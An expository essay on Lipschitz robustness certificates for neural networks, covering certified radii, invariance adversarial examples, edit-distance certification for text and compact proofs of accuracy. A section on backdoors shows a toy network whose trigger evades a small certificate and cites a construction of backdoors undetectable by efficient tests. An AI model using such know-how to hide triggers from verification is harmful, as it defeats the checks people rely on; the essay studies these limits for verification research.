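Suppose the lead of class 1 over class 2 changes by at most C times the change in the input. If the network's lead is m at a tested input, then at distance d from that input it lies between m − C·d and m + C·d. Each tested input therefore gives a range for the lead at any new input x, and the lead at x must lie in all of these ranges.

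A Lipschitz bound C and a list of known outputs restrict the output at a new input x to a range, which is the overlap of the intervals allowed by each known output. They cannot narrow this range further, because the function that takes the highest value in the range at every input fits all the known outputs and never changes faster than C, and so does the function that takes the lowest. If the range at x contains both positive and negative numbers, these two functions give different predictions there. The bound and the known outputs therefore determine the prediction only inside the certified balls, the regions around known inputs where the bound rules out a change of sign.

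If a network has few inputs, a modest number of balls can cover a whole region. For example, suppose we want to check that the small network predicts class 1 whenever x₁ is between 2 and 3 and x₂ is between 0 and 1. At the center of this square, (2.5, 0.5), the lead is 6. The true constant gives a certified radius of 1.41 there, and the corners are only 0.71 away, so one run of the network is enough. The product bound gives a radius of only 0.47, which doesn't reach the corners. But we can cut the square into nine equal squares and run the network at the center of each. The smallest of the nine radii is 0.31, and no point is more than 0.24 from the center of its square, so the nine balls cover the whole region.

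Norm bounds can prove some rules about what a network should do, as well as limits on how much its output should change. Albarghouthi mentions the rule that a network that helps aircraft avoid collisions should choose a right turn if another aircraft approaches from the left.

Covering the space of images with balls would take far too many of them. Even halving each pixel's range divides the space of 28-by-28 images into 2^784 boxes, or about 10^236. A ball of radius 36/255, the usual radius for CIFAR-10, fills less than one part in 10^6000 of the space of 32-by-32 color images. Nearly all of that space is noise, so it is more useful to ask which recognizable changes to a picture fit inside the ball.

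### How large the balls are

A radius of 36/255 allows a change of 36 brightness levels to one color value of one pixel. If a change of the same length is spread evenly over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each value changes by about 0.65 of a level. Hu and colleagues also certify ImageNet images at a radius of 1. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 color image, this is about 0.66 of a level per value.

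The table compares these radii with the lengths of some simple changes. The last row assumes a root-mean-square difference of 10 levels between neighboring values.

| Change | 32 × 32 color image | 224 × 224 color image |
|---|---|---|
| certified radius, for comparison | 0.141 | 1 |
| every value, by one level | 0.217 | 1.52 |
| one pixel, from black to white | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| one-pixel shift, picture half black and half white | 9.80 | 25.9 |
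| one-pixel shift, picture with moderate detail | 2.17 | 15.2 |

Every change in the table falls outside the ball, including a brightening by one level that nobody would notice. A one-pixel shift stays inside only if the root-mean-square difference between neighboring values is less than about two-thirds of a level, which requires an almost blank picture.

Hu and colleagues cite self-driving cars and medical images as reasons for wanting certificates. Between two frames from a moving car, most of the picture shifts by more than a pixel. The classifier may handle such shifts well, but its certificate doesn't show this, though the network's design sometimes does. For example, if a network applies convolutions at every position of an image that wraps around at the edges, and then averages over all positions, its output is the same for every wrap-around shift, whatever its norms are.

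### When the right answer changes inside the ball

Larger certified radii would cover more of the changes people care about, but also changes that alter the right answer. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies invariance adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that their true class changes but the classifier's prediction doesn't. If a classifier is right about an input and the certified ball around it contains an input of another class, the certificate proves that the second input is such an example, because the classifier must give both inputs the same label.

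Suppose a classifier is meant to detect faint stars, and the faintest ones brighten a single color value by 30 levels, which is a change of length 0.118. If the classifier answers "no star" for an empty picture with a certified radius of 0.141, it will provably still answer "no star" when one of these faintest stars appears in that picture.

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether limited changes to MNIST images of handwritten digits could change which digit people saw. For each of 100 digits, a program found the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and moved the original toward it without changing any pixel by more than 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand under the same kind of limit. Forty people then labeled altered and unaltered digits, and an alteration succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. At the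 0.4 limit, 37% of the automatic alterations and 88% of the handmade ones succeeded.

Tramèr and colleagues ran these images through a classifier by Zhang and coworkers, which is proven to be at least 87% accurate on the test set under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the automatic examples, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction says 60%). On the handmade examples, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The proof is correct, and the classifier is as stable as the proof guarantees, but that stability causes errors on these images because the classifier keeps the original label when people see a different one.

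On the successful automatically generated examples, an ordinary classifier agreed with people 51% of the time, compared with 8 to 27% for five classifiers built to resist attacks. Some of those five were not designed for changes this large. But Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks against increasingly large changes, and those that resisted larger changes agreed with people less often on the altered digits.

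Accuracy on the usual test set doesn't reveal the problem because MNIST digits are centered and cleaned up, so the set contains few images like the altered ones. A classifier can do well on it by relying on features that are hard to disturb but have little to do with a digit's shape. One example from Tramèr and colleagues is the number of bright pixels, which is a fairly good clue to an 8 in MNIST but presumably a poor one for handwriting in general. Training on shifted and rotated digits reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

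The balls in this experiment are much larger than those in most Lipschitz certificates. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.4 is a change of length 11.2, about seven times the usual MNIST radius of 1.58. The gap is wider for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a change of length 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry using one of length 22. At a radius of 1, such replacements are a problem only if the right answer depends on very small details.

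The same photographs show why no single radius is right. Random noise of length 19 is barely visible in the goldfinch picture, so a classifier should ignore it. But a classifier that ignores every change of that length will also miss the pineapple.

### Triggers outside the ball

A certificate also doesn't cover changes larger than its radius, so it can't rule out backdoors (hidden responses to a trigger) whose triggers are larger than that. A white 3-by-3 patch on a dark part of a color image changes the image by a length of √27 ≈ 5.2, about 37 times the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 0.141. A network could be certified at that radius on every test image and still respond to such a patch. The certificates do rule out triggers smaller than the radius at those images.

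To see how a backdoor can coexist with a small constant, add a third input t to the small network:

logit 1 = 3·ReLU(x₁), logit 2 = 3·ReLU(x₂) + 3·ReLU(t)

This raises the Lipschitz constant from 3 to 4.24, and the certified radius at (1, 0.2) with t = 0 is 0.4. But if x₁ and x₂ never exceed 4, setting t to 5 always produces class 2, because logit 1 is then at most 12 and logit 2 is at least 15.

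The network is behaving as it should if the input t comes from a sensor that responds only to members of class 2, but it has a backdoor if t is the brightness of a corner pixel. The function and the weights are the same in both cases, so even a complete analysis of the weights can't tell them apart without information about what the inputs represent.

Wurm points to Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, who showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can backdoor a network so that no efficient test distinguishes it from an honestly trained one. Norm products are efficient to compute, so they can't reveal such a backdoor, although any valid certificate still limits how small its trigger can be. The result concerns a particular construction, so it doesn't imply that all backdoors are hidden this well.

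### Properties that aren't about small changes

Some safety rules limit a network's output, and a Lipschitz bound can prove that a network obeys them. The small network outputs zero when its input is zero, so for any input of length at most 2, its output has length at most 6. The product bound guarantees only that the output has length at most 18. A similar calculation could prove that a network never commands a robot to exceed a speed limit, one of Albarghouthi's examples of a safety property.

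Other rules restrict which outputs can occur together. Albarghouthi describes a network that reports which objects in a picture are on top of which others. It should never report that A is on B, B is on C and C is on A. The product bound can't show that the network obeys this rule, because a network that reports this impossible arrangement for every picture has a Lipschitz constant of 0.

A sensitivity bound also cannot establish that a model's answers are true. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" becomes false if we replace "Canberra" with "Sydney", but a translation into Finnish changes every word except "Canberra" and remains true. Similar wording is therefore a poor guide to whether two sentences are both true. A certificate could at most prove that a model keeps giving the same answer when the question changes slightly, and that answer might be false.

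A sensitivity bound alone cannot establish that a model refuses harmful requests. People can ask for the same dangerous instructions in countless ways, and nobody has a mathematical definition that covers exactly those requests. Certified balls around a list of known requests would not cover a request in entirely different words. A model that complies with every request on the list could also be certified as stable.

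These examples support the claim that a sensitivity bound cannot establish most of what people want to know about a network's behavior. The three main replies are that one can choose a better distance, measure distances inside the network, or use more information about the weights than their norms.

### Measuring text by edits

Euclidean distance makes little sense for text, but the Lipschitz condition works with other distances. Abad Rocamora and colleagues use the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. Changing "cat" to "cart" takes one edit.

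Their classifier turns each character into a vector, slides a convolution along the text, adds up the results over all positions and multiplies the total by a last matrix. To follow an edit through the network, they use a similar edit distance for sequences of vectors, in which inserting or deleting a vector costs its length and replacing one vector by another costs the length of their difference. The bound on the lead of one class over another is then a product of three factors:

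- The vectors for the characters determine the effect of one edit, which is at most the length of the longest vector or the largest distance between two vectors, whichever is greater.
- The convolution multiplies this by at most the sum of the norms of its kernel's matrices, one for each position in the kernel.
- The last matrix multiplies it by at most the length of the difference between the two classes' weights.

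Dividing the lead by this product and rounding down gives the number of edits certified not to change the prediction. With a lead of 2.7 and a product of 1, that number is two. Abad Rocamora and colleagues divide each layer's output by that layer's bound during training, so that the product never exceeds 1.

For each dataset, the table shows results for the version of the classifier with the most certificates at two edits. The exact figures for one edit come from running the classifier on every possible edited text.

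| Dataset | Accuracy | Exact, 1 edit | Certified, 1 edit | Certified, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.80% | 62.07% | 38.80% | 13.93% |
| SST-2 | 69.69% | 45.22% | 18.69% | 1.83% |
| IMDB | 69.57% | 61.00% | 28.73% | 6.80% |
| Fake-News | 98.00% | 92.00% | 91.33% | 75.33% |

The Fake-News figures come from only 50 articles because the exact check took over 16 minutes per article. On AG-News, a collection of news articles, the exact check took about 29 seconds per text and the certificate about 0.01 seconds. Checking every pair of edits was too slow on all four datasets.

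Getting these certificates lowers accuracy a lot. On SST-2, the same kind of network reaches 86 to 89% accuracy with ordinary training, but without certificates. The networks are also tiny, with one convolutional layer. Abad Rocamora and colleagues name several obstacles to extending the method to transformers. Most transformers group characters into tokens, and nobody has a bound on how much one edit can change the tokens. Standard attention also has no global Lipschitz constant.

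The right answer can still change inside the ball under the new distance. "The film is now funny" and "The film is not funny" differ by one character. If a classifier correctly labels the first sentence as positive and is certified to keep that label under any one-character edit, it must wrongly label the second as positive too.

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. They prove that finding such a distance is as hard as finding a perfect classifier. Given an aligned distance and one labeled example per class, we could classify every input correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance in which two inputs are close if it puts them in the same class and far apart otherwise. So a better distance can describe a specific kind of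 change, such as typing errors, but a distance that captures meaning requires solving the original classification task.

### Measuring distances inside the network

One could also apply the bound to an internal representation, the list of numbers that a middle layer passes on. If the later layers have a small Lipschitz constant, the prediction is stable within a ball of representations. A guarantee about inputs also requires showing which inputs the earlier layers map into that ball.

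A representation may also place inputs close together when they should be far apart. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier findings that this is common in ordinary networks. When this happens, the certified ball in the representation contains inputs with different correct answers.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how errors build up when one tries to reason about representations through a whole network. It uses a crosscoder, a tool trained to describe the activations of all layers in terms of a single list of features. The description is never exact. If layer l has Lipschitz constant K_l, the error bound grows as follows:

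error after layer l ≤ K_l · (error after layer l − 1) + (new error at layer l)

If every layer's Lipschitz constant is 2 and every layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound after ten layers is 0.01·(2¹⁰ − 1) = 10.23. In experiments with small language models, mainly one with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the bounds were informative within a single feed-forward layer, but the errors were too large for a useful bound on the whole model. The experiments were part of work on proving how well a model performs, an approach that an earlier experiment had tested on a much simpler task.

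### Proving accuracy from the weights

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention layer, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The transformers differed only in the random choices made during training. Their average accuracy over all 64⁴ ≈ 16.8 million possible input sequences was 99.92%.

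Each proof consists of a program that computes a lower bound on a transformer's accuracy from its weights, and a theorem that the bound is valid for every transformer with this design. Gross and colleagues measured the length of a proof by how much arithmetic the program does. The simplest program runs the transformer on every sequence. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the transformer works, but the amount of arithmetic grows exponentially with sequence length.

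Gross and colleagues worked out the transformers' mechanism to find shorter proofs. The transformers attend more to larger numbers and copy the numbers they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, and the order of the numbers hardly matters.

One proof uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. The transformer is right about the sequence (5, 20, 63, 8) if it is right about every simpler sequence that keeps the largest number, 63, and the last number, 8, and fills the other places with at most one further number from the original. Many sequences share the same simpler ones, so the proof has far fewer cases to check.

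Even shorter proofs avoid going through all combinations of three numbers by replacing parts of the calculation with their worst case, or by replacing a matrix with a simpler one and bounding the error. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, and the table shows five of them.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| run every sequence | about 10¹⁴ | 99.92% |
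| check only the simpler sequences | about 30 million | 95.31% |
| short proof based on the mechanism | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| short proof with a simplified matrix and a careful error bound | about 2 million | 63.3% |
| the same, with an error bound from singular values alone | about 2 million | 0.0003% |

The last two rows compare a bound that uses only a norm with one that uses more detailed information. Both simplify the same matrix, which carries the last number's direct effect on the output. Bounding the error by singular values alone allows for the worst possible effect on every answer, which makes the proof worthless. The more detailed bound uses how much the entries within a row of the matrix differ, which limits how far the error can raise one possible answer's logit relative to another's.

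A similar failure occurred with the product of matrices that determines attention. This product mostly gives larger numbers more attention, and the rest of it is tiny. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large. The product bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is too large for the same reason. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors in a network don't add up.

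Among proofs of similar length, the accuracy bounds were higher for transformers that followed the described mechanism more closely. For one type of short proof, how closely a transformer followed the mechanism accounted for about 41% of the variation in the bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to judge explanations of a network, since a more faithful explanation should give a higher bound or a shorter proof.

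The experiment shows that one can prove a network's accuracy from its weights, though not from a norm bound alone. Such a proof needs an exact definition of the right answer, a known set of inputs and an understanding of the particular network. Truthfulness and harmfulness lack the kind of exact definition that "the largest of four numbers" has.

Unlike a certified radius, a proof of average accuracy doesn't guarantee anything about a particular input. A transformer with a proven accuracy of 95.31% could still be wrong about every sequence that begins with 17, because those make up only 1.6% of all sequences.
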